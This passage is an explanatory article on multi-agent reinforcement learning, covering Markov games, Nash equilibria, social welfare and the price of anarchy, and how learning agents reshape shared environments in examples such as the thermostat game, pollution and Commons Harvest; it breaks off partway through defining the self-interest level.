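# Learning agents that reshape a shared environment, and mediators that raise social welfare

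## Markov games, equilibrium and social welfare

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Often each agent has its own reward, as with vehicles on one road network, firms that set prices in one market, or boats that fish one stock. An agent that changes the environment then also changes how much reward the others can collect. These agents tend to settle into a pattern of behaviour that none of them can gain by leaving alone, but that often yields less total reward than they could have reached together. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several remedies, including third parties that act for or advise the agents, payments between agents, and central authorities that tax the agents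 or redesign the environment.

Lloyd Shapley published the Markov game model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) applied it to learning agents, using the name "Markov game". Littman objected that the formalism then in use allowed only one adaptive agent and treated any others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

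### The parts of a Markov game

In a Markov game, $n$ agents act in a sequence of steps. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and the agents simultaneously pick actions, which form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state will be $s'$, and a reward function $r_i(s, a)$ gives agent $i$ its reward for the step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier states or actions.

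In the fishing example, the state is the size of the stock, the actions are the catches, the transition function describes how the remaining fish breed, and each boat's reward is its profit. The transition function depends on every boat's catch, so a large catch today lowers everybody's profit next year.

The last part is a discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$, which sets how much future reward counts. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 2 at every step forever has a discounted total of $2/(1-0.9) = 20$.

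A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for choosing actions from what it observes. It may be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each action. The value of a state to agent $i$ is the discounted reward it can expect from there on when all agents follow their policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

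The superscript is $\pi$ rather than $\pi_i$ because an agent's value depends on every agent's policy. With a single agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A prisoner's dilemma

The smallest interesting Markov game has one state, one step and two agents with two actions each. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs, the first agent's listed first.

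| | Second agent defects | Second agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| First agent defects | 0, 0 | 7, −5 |
| First agent cooperates | −5, 7 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent that switches from defection to cooperation lowers its own payoff by 5 (from 7 to 2, or from 0 to −5) and raises the other's by 7. The switch therefore increases their total payoff by 2. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, but either would get 7 by defecting while the other cooperates.

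### Learning while others learn

A reinforcement learner usually starts without knowing the transition function or the other agents' policies, and has to work from experience. In a common design called actor-critic, which Ivanov and colleagues use, each agent has two trained components: an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current state. After every step the algorithm computes the gap between what happened and what the critic had predicted,

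$$\delta = r_i + \gamma \hat V_i(s') - \hat V_i(s),$$

where $\hat V_i$ is the critic's estimate. A positive gap means that the step went better than predicted, and the algorithm makes the action just taken a little more probable in that situation. After a negative gap it makes the action less probable. The critic's estimate also moves toward the observed result. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the critic predicts 2 because both agents have been cooperating, and that the agent then happens to defect. It receives 7, the gap is 5, and defection becomes more likely next time.

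This procedure has good theoretical support when the environment is stationary. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that all the other agents keep fixed policies. One can then average over their actions, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed transition probabilities and rewards. If the others are learning too, those averages change during training, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold. If the partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 90% of the time, for example, defection earns 6.3 on average and cooperation 1.3. If the partner learns to cooperate only 10% of the time, the same two actions earn 0.7 and −4.3, so all the agent's earlier estimates are wrong even though the rules of the game have not changed.

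Here the drift does not change the ranking of the two actions, since defection always earns 5 more, but in other games it can. In the stag hunt, two agents earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together, an agent that hunts it alone earns 1, and an agent that hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Hunting the stag is better only while the partner does so with probability above 2/3. A learner's best action can therefore change partway through training because of what another learner has learned.

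### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest value it can get against the policies the others are using. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by changing its own alone. With $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, the condition is

$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*,\, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i.$$

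Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, that "counters" itself. One set counters another if each player's strategy in the first earns that player the most possible against the other players' strategies in the second. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

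In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a defector earns 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Against a cooperator, it earns 7 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Defection is the best response in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Trained policies seldom meet the equilibrium condition exactly, so researchers often use an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Mutual cooperation here is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 5, which is more than the 2 each agent earns by cooperating.

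Equilibrium implies stability but guarantees nothing about payoffs. Nash observed that, outside two-player zero-sum games, two equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs. The stag hunt, for example, has one equilibrium where both agents hunt the stag and get 4 each, and another where both chase hares and get 3 each. A report that agents in this game "converged to an equilibrium" does not specify which one they reached.

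### Equilibrium when the state can change

In a game with many states, the usual refinement is the Markov perfect equilibrium. Each agent's policy depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state, including states that play would not normally reach. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that "perfect" refers to the second requirement. Garrido-Merchán credits Fink and Takahashi with independently proving in 1964 that such an equilibrium exists in discounted games with finitely many states and actions.

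One can picture it as a separate one-round game at every state, in which the payoff for a joint action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

$$u_i^s(a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V_i(s')\right].$$

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the agents play a Nash equilibrium in every one of these games. The second term can change which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose the two agents face the prisoner's dilemma above at every step for as long as both cooperate, and any defection ruins the environment for good, so all later rewards are 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, permanent cooperation is worth 20 to each agent, while a defector gets 7 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, as it is for any discount factor of at least 5/7, where $2/(1-\gamma)$ equals 7. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium,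 since an agent that expects the other to defect loses 5 by cooperating and gains nothing in return.

If the agents repeat the plain dilemma forever, without the possibility of ruin, there is only one state. A policy that depends on the state alone then cannot react to past play, so the only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection. Cooperation becomes possible again if policies may also depend on the history of play. Each agent can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. The threshold is again 5/7, because the agents' memory of a defection now leads to the same lasting loss that the ruined environment caused before. Based on results of this kind, Garrido-Merchán warns that if one learning algorithm has a memory and another does not, a difference in how often they cooperate may be due mostly to the memory rather than the learning rule.

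### Social welfare and the price of anarchy

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one, since both agents go from 0 to 2. Social welfare is cruder. It turns all the agents' payoffs into a single score, usually their sum (other formulas give more weight to the worst-off agent):

$$W(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\pi}(s_0),$$

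with $s_0$ the starting state. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has welfare 0, a lone defection has welfare $7 - 5 = 2$, and mutual cooperation has welfare 4. The agents have 4 available and their only equilibrium delivers 0. The middle case shows how the two yardsticks come apart. Going from mutual defection to a lone defection raises welfare by 2, but it is no Pareto improvement, because the agent that switches to cooperation falls from 0 to −5.

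Adding agents' rewards together also assumes that their units are comparable. Multiplying the first agent's payoffs by ten leaves its incentives unchanged, but the total is then highest when it exploits the second agent ($70 - 5 = 65$, against $20 + 2 = 22$ for mutual cooperation). The designer of a simulation chooses the reward scale, so a welfare figure partly reflects that choice.

The price of anarchy measures what is lost when agents pursue their own rewards. It is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium:

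$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{\min_{\pi \in \text{equilibria}} W(\pi)}.$$

For costs, where less is better, the fraction is inverted. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the best total. In the stag hunt, the best total is 8 and the worst equilibrium gives 6, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Hunting the stag together is also an equilibrium, so the loss comes entirely from players settling on the worse one.

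In the prisoner's dilemma the ratio would be 4/0, which has no finite value. The ratio depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 5 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged but makes the totals 14 and 10, so the ratio becomes 1.4. The ratio is informative for quantities with a natural zero, such as travel time. For arbitrary rewards, the difference in welfare is safer to use because it is 4 in both versions.

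Ivanov and colleagues want high welfare to be reached in an equilibrium under the agents' original rewards. They object to simply giving every agent the sum of all rewards, because this removes the conflict of interest only in the model. An agent trained to give up its own gains for the common good is easily exploited by a defector from outside, and a designer who can write a self-driving vehicle's reward cannot write its user's. The objection is strong when the agents answer to different owners, and much weaker when one company trains and runs the whole fleet.

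### Mediators and planners

A mediator is an added party that tries to raise the agents' welfare while they pursue their own rewards. Ivanov and colleagues study a mediator that chooses actions only for agents that agree to let it, which is called delegating. An agent that declines plays for itself, with the same actions and rewards as without the mediator. Weaker mediators only recommend actions, and the theory of correlated equilibrium describes when agents will follow those recommendations.

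A planner sets rules, taxes or the layout of the environment for everyone without asking each agent's consent. Garrido-Merchán mentions work in which a learned planner sets taxes and learning agents respond to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a planner could impose a fine of 6 for each defection. Since defection gains an agent only 5, cooperation would become the best response for both agents, even if one of them would have opposed the fine.

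Agents' freedom to refuse a mediator limits what it can do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cautions that such third parties may become ineffective where collective and individual interests conflict strongly. The literature also uses the term "mediator" loosely. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the mediator decides which agent leads and, at the end of a game, can threaten to shift reward from one agent to another. Power over other agents' rewards is a planner's tool unless each agent can decline the arrangement and still play the original game.

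## How agents reshape a shared environment

In a Markov game, one agent's action can change another agent's current reward. It can also change the next state, which affects the other agent's later rewards. Economists call an effect on others an externality when the party causing it neither pays nor is paid for it. An externality that works through a lasting change in the environment is a stateful externality. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, uses this term for pollution that builds up while an agent hurries toward its goal.

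### From one agent's action to another's reward

In the fishing example, a large catch leaves a smaller stock next season, even if the boat that took it never returns. The other boats then catch less per hour, and some fishing grounds may no longer cover the cost of fuel. This changes both their rewards and their useful options. If the boat had instead blocked the harbour entrance for an hour, the others would have lost that hour, but the next day would have started as usual.

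A small effect can become large if it persists. Suppose an action reduces another agent's reward by 1 in the current step, and 90% of the damage remains from each step to the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted loss is $1/(1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.9) \approx 5.3$. The acting agent usually stays in the changed environment, so it bears part of the damage too.

The outcome depends on what the agents want from the state. If they want different values of one variable, they waste effort working against each other. If they all draw on one stock, or pollute it, they tend to overuse it. If one agent's building or clearing benefits everyone, agents tend to do too little of it.

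### Opposed targets: the thermostat example

Two agents share a room, and each can heat or cool it. Let $x$ be the temperature relative to where the room stays if nobody touches it. The agents push by $a_1$ and $a_2$, with negative numbers for cooling, so $x = a_1 + a_2$. Agent 1 wants $x = 1$ and agent 2 wants $x = -1$. Each loses the squared distance from its target plus half the square of its own effort:

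$$u_1 = -(x-1)^2 - 0.5\,a_1^2, \qquad u_2 = -(x+1)^2 - 0.5\,a_2^2.$$

Agent 1's best response sets the derivative of $u_1$ with respect to $a_1$ to zero, with $a_2$ held fixed. This gives $-2(x-1) - a_1 = 0$, or $a_1 = 2(1-x)$. The same step for agent 2 gives $a_2 = -2(1+x)$. Adding the two equations gives $x = -4x$, which only $x = 0$ satisfies, so $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = -2$. Each payoff is concave in the agent's own action, so these are best responses, and the Nash equilibrium is unique. Each agent loses 1 because the room is one degree from its target and 2 because of its effort, for a payoff of −3.

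This gives a social welfare of

$$W = -2x^2 - 2 - 0.5\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2).$$

The total payoff is highest when neither agent acts. The temperature is 0, as in equilibrium, but each agent gets −1 instead of −3. In equilibrium, each agent therefore loses 2 through actions that cancel out. The price of anarchy, measured as the ratio of total losses, is $6/2 = 3$. The remaining loss of 1 each comes from the agents' disagreement, and no arrangement can raise the total payoff above −2.

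Each agent gains by leaving the optimum, so the two don't stay there. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1's best push is 2/3, which raises its own payoff from −1 to −1/3 and lowers agent 2's from −1 to about −2.8. Agent 2's best reply is a push of −10/9, and agent 1 then raises its push to 38/27 (about 1.4). If they keep taking turns, the temperature swings above and below 0 by less each time, while their pushes approach 2 and −2.

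Lowering the penalty on effort leaves both agents worse off. If the penalty is $c\,a_i^2$ instead of $0.5\,a_i^2$, the equilibrium pushes are $1/c$ and $-1/c$, and each agent gets $-1 - 1/c$. With $c = 0.1$, each pushes by 10 and gets −11. With no penalty there is no equilibrium, since agent 1 would always set the temperature to 1 and agent 2 would always set it to −1. *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets* has a related result for economic policymakers who share a variable that evolves over time. If one of them has enough policy tools to reach its own targets, then either the others' policies have no effect on the shared variables, or no equilibrium in state-dependent policies exists unless everyone agrees on the target values.

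The thermostat's final temperature lies between the two agents' targets, because if the room were warmer than both wanted, both would be cooling it. *Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions and Commitment Versus Discretion in a Monetary Union* describes a model in which a central bank and governments have different ideal levels of output and inflation. The equilibrium can put output, inflation or both beyond the ideal levels of all of them. This model has two target variables, so an authority may accept a worse level of one to improve the other.

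### When the temperature carries over

So far, the room has returned to its original temperature before each new round. Now suppose a share $\rho$ of the deviation remains, so the temperature after the next pushes is $x' = \rho x + a_1 + a_2$. The payoffs are the same except that $x'$ replaces $x$, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the room has settled at 0, the table gives the Markov perfect equilibrium in which each agent's push is a linear function of the current temperature.

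| Share carried over | Each agent's effort | Payoff per agent and round | Payoff with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1 |
| 50% | 2.7 | −4.7 | −1 |
| 100% | 4.3 | −10.2 | −1 |

Effort rises because a push now benefits the agent in later rounds too. Suppose carry-over is full and agent 1 makes the room one degree warmer than planned. In the next round, agent 2 cools the room by an extra 0.408 degrees, so 0.592 of the extra degree remains if agent 1 keeps its own push unchanged. The same fraction of what is left remains after each later round. The total discounted benefit is therefore $1/(1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.592) \approx 2.14$ times the benefit in a single round. Equilibrium effort rises from 2 to $2 \cdot 2.14 \approx 4.3$, but the room stays at 0.

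This version has only one equilibrium with linear policies, but other games of the same kind can have several. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, study games with one shared number as the state, quadratic costs and $N$ agents. They derive conditions under which the symmetric version has up to $2^N - 2$ equilibria. They also find equilibria in which discounting keeps every agent's total cost finite although the state never settles. For example, if the state grows by 4% per round, its square grows by about 8%, but a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the weight on each successive round by 10%. An agent's total cost therefore stays finite and can look acceptable even though the state grows without limit.

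The outcome also depends on what agents can observe. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (2011) notes that the continuous-time relatives of these games often have more than one Nash equilibrium, and that the equilibria depend strongly on the players' information. An agent that sees the current temperature can respond to the other agent's last push, but one that commits to a schedule in advance cannot. Anyone reporting a price of anarchy for a game with a lasting state therefore needs to say what the agents can observe.

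### Common stocks

In the fishing example, everyone wants the state to move in the same direction, toward a larger stock of fish. But each fisher keeps the whole profit from their own catch and bears only part of the loss it causes later. Pollution has the same structure, except that everyone prefers less of it. Commons Harvest and Clean Up, two standard test environments for learning agents, build on problems of this type.

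*A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) solves a pollution game exactly. There are $n$ players, the game ends at time $T$, and all emissions add to one stock that does not decay. Let $b_i$ be the rate at which player $i$ would emit if pollution did no harm, and $d_i$ the harm that a unit of pollution does to player $i$ per unit of time. At time $t$, the emission rates are

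$$u_i^{\text{Nash}}(t) = b_i - d_i\,(T-t), \qquad u_i^{\text{coop}}(t) = b_i - (d_1 + \dots + d_n)(T-t).$$

A unit of pollution emitted at time $t$ stays in the stock for the remaining $T - t$. In equilibrium, each player cuts its emissions in proportion to the harm the unit will do to that player alone, whereas under cooperation it cuts them in proportion to the harm to all players. The equilibrium and cooperative emission rates converge as $t$ approaches $T$, because late pollution has little time to do damage.

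With two identical players, $b = 10$, $d = 1$, $T = 5$ and a stock that starts at 0, each player initially emits at a rate of 5 in the Nash equilibrium and 0 under cooperation. The final stock is 75 in equilibrium and 50 under cooperation. For any number of players, the equilibrium stock is at least as high as the cooperative one. Even cooperating players end with some pollution, because emissions have private value here and the goal is not to minimize the stock.

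In Helou's simulation, a reinforcement learner shows this kind of overuse. An agent moves along a line toward a goal and has three actions. A fast move pollutes heavily, a slow one pollutes moderately, and a detour is worse for the agent but removes accumulated pollution. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly. Pollution lowers the reward of a second party, the principal, at every step and again at the end. The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Without a subsidy, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast move, pollution built up, and the sum of the two parties' rewards stayed low. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised that sum and reduced the pollution left at the end.

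Helou measures welfare directly, which few simulations of changing environments do. But only one agent acts on the environment, so the experiment isolates the externality but does not show how several polluters respond to one another.

### Building and clearing

A change to the environment can also help others. Suppose that digging a well reduces an agent's reward by 10, and the well then gives each of four agents 0.8 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the water is worth $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$ to each of them. The group would gain $32 - 10 = 22$, but no single agent will dig, because it would lose 10 and gain only 8.

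With a discount factor of 0.95, agents are patient enough that the water is worth 16 to each of them, so an agent would dig if nobody else did. But every agent would rather someone else dug. There are four equilibria in which exactly one agent digs, one for each possible digger, and learners may take a long time to settle on which one.

### Niche construction in evolving populations

In niche construction, organisms change their surroundings and later generations inherit the change. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, simulated this in populations that evolve by mutation and selection. No individual learns or plans, but selection changes behaviour over generations somewhat as training changes a policy.

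Their world consists of up to 100 niches in a row, each with a single number for its environmental state. A fixed part of that number depends on the niche's position. The rest, $b$, is what its inhabitants have done to it. From one generation $g$ to the next,

$$b_g = 0.5\, b_{g-1} + \sum_k a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the push of individual $k$, positive or negative. This is close to the thermostat with 50% carry-over, except that many individuals push and their preferred states can evolve. If the pushes add up to the same amount every generation, the accumulated change approaches twice that amount. A higher state also lets a niche support more individuals.

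Each individual has four genes, which set the state it prefers, how far from that state it can tolerate, how fast it mutates, and how much it changes the state of the niche where it reproduces. An individual's fitness falls as the niche's state moves away from its preference, and it dies if no niche is within its tolerance.

With a single niche, the population died out in all ten runs, half the time because it pushed the state up and half because it pushed the state down. It died out in four of ten runs with 20 niches, three with 50, and two with 100. Having other niches helped because the population could leave one and let the damage fade, while in a single niche the changes kept accumulating.

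Two patterns appeared in the runs with 100 niches when all individuals competed in one common pool. In nine of ten runs, the population drifted to one end of the row. A small chance imbalance in the pushes moved the state, selection favoured individuals that preferred the new state, and their descendants pushed further in the same direction. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier call this an arms race. In the other pattern, individuals lowered the state of their niche until nobody could live there, moved to the neighbouring niches, did the same there, and came back once the original had recovered. The run that Nisioti and Moulin-Frier examine in detail ended in extinction. When individuals competed separately within each niche, the variance of pushes among those sharing a niche was about a hundred times smaller.

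The study tracks extinctions, genetic diversity, the spread of the population across niches and the competition to reproduce. Its closest measure of welfare is population size. Under common competition, the niche-building population was at first smaller than one that could not alter its niches, but later caught up or, in some runs, overtook it. The study does not calculate how many individuals the niches could have supported under the best joint behaviour, so its results do not give a price of anarchy.

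### Terraforming in JaxLife

*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) simulates a richer world in which a neural network controls each agent. Agents take energy from the land, move, send messages and reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered networks. They can also spend energy to terraform the land, changing properties such as how much food it produces. The land slowly drifts back toward a base state. This happens fastest where its maximum energy is highest, so improvements to the richest land need the most upkeep. Programmable robots can do much of the same work without using energy.

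In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents reshaped the land into food-producing diagonal stripes and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same stripes and helped raise food production. Energy use rose sharply during this period, then fell when the structure later collapsed. With 256 agents, the simulation went through booms and sharp declines, which Lu and colleagues trace to the exhaustion of the main food source. The land's average fertility also tended to fall with 256 agents, but stayed roughly constant with fewer.

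Energy use per agent, which Lu and colleagues treat as a sign of technological progress, is a poor guide to welfare. In the thermostat example, the agents spend more effort in the worse of the two outcomes, so a measure of energy use would rank that outcome higher. Lu and colleagues left whether agents behaved selfishly or altruistically to future work, and cautioned that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions.

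In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), agents could spend a little energy to release a chemical into their neighbourhood. In a sham version, they spent the same energy but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the chemical was plentiful in the real version, yet the complexity of the agents' action sequences was 0.068 in both. By this measure, the agents had changed their environment without changing how they behaved. This null result comes from one system with a restricted genetic code. The sham control is useful because, without it, the effect of spending energy is easy to mistake for an effect of the altered environment.

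*TerraLingua* (2026) replaces evolved networks with large language models, which generate text and choose the agents' actions. The agents need energy, have limited lifespans and can leave written artifacts that outlast them. Later agents can read and build on these texts, so lasting changes to the environment can also change what others know. The study reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at governance, and traces differences between runs to particular innovations and forms of organisation. It mainly examines whether such a society keeps producing new things, which can happen whether payoffs are high or low.

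### Reinforcement learners that take up farming

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suggested testing their findings with reinforcement learners in grid worlds. Moulin-Frier later took part in such a study, *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026). Each agent learns separately and receives only its own reward. The most nutritious plant is uncommon because a worthless weed crowds it out. A wild plant grows without help but gives little reward. Agents can remove weeds, carry water and spread seeds, each for a small penalty, and any agent can eat the resulting crop.

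Groups of four agents learned to farm without instruction. They began by gathering wild plants, then gradually moved less, removed weeds in summer, and spread water and seeds in winter. This happened only when wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future reward, for example with a discount factor of 0.999. When wild food was plentiful, they kept gathering it, although Hamon and colleagues say farming could still have earned them more. They attribute this to gathering being a local optimum, where small changes in behaviour make an agent worse off, so trial and error rarely produces a working farm.

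The researchers slowly reduced the growth of wild food until the agents switched from gathering to farming. When the researchers restored that growth, the agents kept farming. In a simplified mathematical model without learning, universal gathering and universal farming are both stable under a range of conditions, much like the two equilibria of the stag hunt, so the outcome depends on where the population started.

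Farming did not appear in groups of more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to cheaters, which eat the crop without sharing the work. When agents kept their positions from one training episode to the next, the limit rose to about ten. The team then let agents with high cumulative reward produce copies of themselves and removed those with low reward. A farming population then grew to 32, the maximum the simulation allowed, even though successful cheaters could be copied too. The team interprets copying as a simple form of social learning that protects farming against cheaters. Gradual growth may also explain part of the effect, since newcomers start with a trained policy in a group that already farms, while agents in a large fixed group must all discover farming at once.

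## How selfish learners settle, and how much welfare they lose

In the thermostat example, the total payoff is highest if neither agent pushes. Suppose the agents start there and, in every round, simultaneously best-respond to each other's previous push. If the other agent last pushed with effort $e$, the best response is to push in the opposite direction with effort $e' = \tfrac{2}{3}(1+e)$.

| Round | Effort of each agent | Payoff each expects | Payoff each gets |
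|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | | −1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.22 |
| 2 | 1.11 | −0.93 | −1.62 |
| 3 | 1.41 | −1.49 | −1.99 |
| 4 | 1.60 | −1.93 | −2.29 |
| Limit | 2 | −3 | −3 |

The expected payoff assumes that the other agent repeats its previous push. After round 1, for example, each agent has a payoff of −1.22 and expects to raise it to −0.93 by pushing harder. Both push harder, so both end up with −1.62.

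### Why the thermostat agents converge

The best-response formula implies $2 - e' = \tfrac{2}{3}(2 - e)$, so the distance to the equilibrium effort of 2 shrinks by a third in every round. After ten rounds, each agent's effort is 1.97 and its payoff is −2.93. If one agent pushes harder, the other pushes back two-thirds as much, and each later response shrinks by the same factor, so any disturbance dies out. If the penalty on effort is $c\,a_i^2$, the factor is $1/(1+c)$ instead of 2/3. With $c = 0.1$, the agents need almost 50 rounds to close 99% of the distance, compared with 12 in the original example.

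If the agents take turns, a single function describes where they are heading:

$$\Phi = 2a_1 - 2a_2 - x^2 - 0.5\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2).$$

$\Phi$ is a potential function, which means that when one agent changes its push, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Every best response therefore raises $\Phi$ until the agents reach its peak, which is the Nash equilibrium. Learners that adjust their pushes in small steps also raise $\Phi$. Between the starting point and the equilibrium, $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 4, while social welfare falls from −2 to −6.

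### Cycles and false stops

If a third agent with a target of 0 is added, simultaneous updates no longer converge. The equilibrium is still unique, with pushes of 2, 0 and −2. But if the room is 0.1 degrees too warm, all three agents correct for the whole error at once, and the room ends up 0.13 degrees too cold. The error then grows to 0.18, then 0.24, and reaches about 1.8 after ten rounds. If each agent moves only halfway to its best response, the error shrinks to zero, so convergence can depend on a low learning rate.

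In other games, best responses never settle. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Whoever is losing wants to switch, so the agents cycle through the four combinations forever. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random.

A shared resource can produce cycles too. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) restates a 2016 result by Weitz and colleagues about a population whose members consume either a little or a lot. The choice with the higher payoff spreads. High consumption always has the higher payoff when the resource is abundant, but low consumption may have it when the resource is depleted. With the payoffs in one of the paper's examples, suppose that switching from high to low consumption in the depleted state raises a member's payoff by 1 when everyone else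 consumes a lot. The resource settles at a steady level if the same switch raises the payoff by less than 1.05 (and does not lower it too much) when everyone else consumes a little. Above 1.05, the population alternates between low and high consumption, and the resource swings ever closer to full abundance and full depletion in turn.

Learners can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained five agents in Externality Mushrooms, a grid world in which a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it and a green one gives 2 split among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. The agents ate almost only red ones. Each would have earned more by switching to green, because the others would later have eaten the extra green mushrooms and it would have received a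 share of the reward, but that benefit came too late for the learning algorithm to link it to the original choice. The agents did learn to eat green mushrooms when training began with one agent and the others were added gradually, so a low reward after training is weak evidence of a conflict of interest.

### How the starting point selects an equilibrium

In games with several stable outcomes, the starting point can determine which one learners reach. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) models a large population of Q-learners on a network. Their actions change a shared resource, whose level runs from 0 to 1 and which they do not observe. Each agent keeps one Q-value for cooperation and one for defection. The resource grows when the share of agents that cooperate exceeds $1/(1+\theta)$, where $\theta$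 is how much cooperation restores the resource relative to how much defection depletes it. The threshold is 91% for $\theta = 0.1$, 50% for $\theta = 1$ and 33% for $\theta = 2$.

In one version, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma when the resource is depleted, but when it is abundant, cooperation is always the better choice. Populations that began with little cooperation and a low resource ended in depletion and defection, even with $\theta = 2$. Those with better starting conditions reached abundance and widespread cooperation. The payoff per encounter is 5 for mutual cooperation in the abundant state and 1 for mutual defection in the depleted state, so starting conditions can change welfare by a factor of nearly five.

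The outcome also depended on how fast the resource changed. When there was little cooperation at the start, a fast-changing resource ran out before the agents had learned anything. At the slowest speed tested, cooperation spread in time and the resource recovered fully. In another version of the model, agents do better by cooperating when the resource is low. At the fastest setting in that version, the resource ran out in a single round. The agents then learned to cooperate, but this had no effect because an exhausted resource cannot regrow in the model. These results come from a population-average approximation, which Wang and colleagues checked against simulated agents, but with different payoffs from those in the first version.

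### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Most evidence on how much welfare learning agents lose comes from two grid worlds, Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained independent agents on a shared resource in the forerunner of Commons Harvest. Their paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, uses the results to study how exclusion, sustainability and inequality are related. An agent that can keep rivals away from a patch of apples has a reason to leave some apples so that more grow back, but the excluded agents get less. Clean Up comes from a 2018 study of inequity aversion by Hughes and colleagues. Both games are now part of Melting Pot, a suite of test environments from 2021.

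In the version of Commons Harvest that Willis and colleagues use, seven agents pick apples from six patches and get a reward of 1 per apple. Apples regrow faster when more remain in the patch. Once an agent takes the last apple in a patch, none regrow there for the rest of the episode.

In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples whose growth depends on how clean a nearby river is. Pollution builds up over time and slows the apples' growth, which stops when pollution reaches 40%. Cleaning the river earns no direct reward and leaves an agent less time to pick apples. Clean Up therefore tests whether agents will do work that benefits everyone, while Commons Harvest tests whether they can hold back from taking.

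Willis and colleagues began with one agent in Commons Harvest and added others, each trained on its own reward. With two to four agents, the apples kept growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents stripped the patches early and their total reward collapsed. With more agents, each one bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Overharvesting raised an agent's reward at first, but once all the agents did it, they were all worse off.

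The selfish agents in Clean Up sometimes cleaned the river. In one recorded run, three of them cleaned at the start, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and went back to cleaning only when no more apples were growing.

### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues measure how far agents' interests diverge by how much reward they would have to share before cooperation pays. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so its reward becomes

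$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

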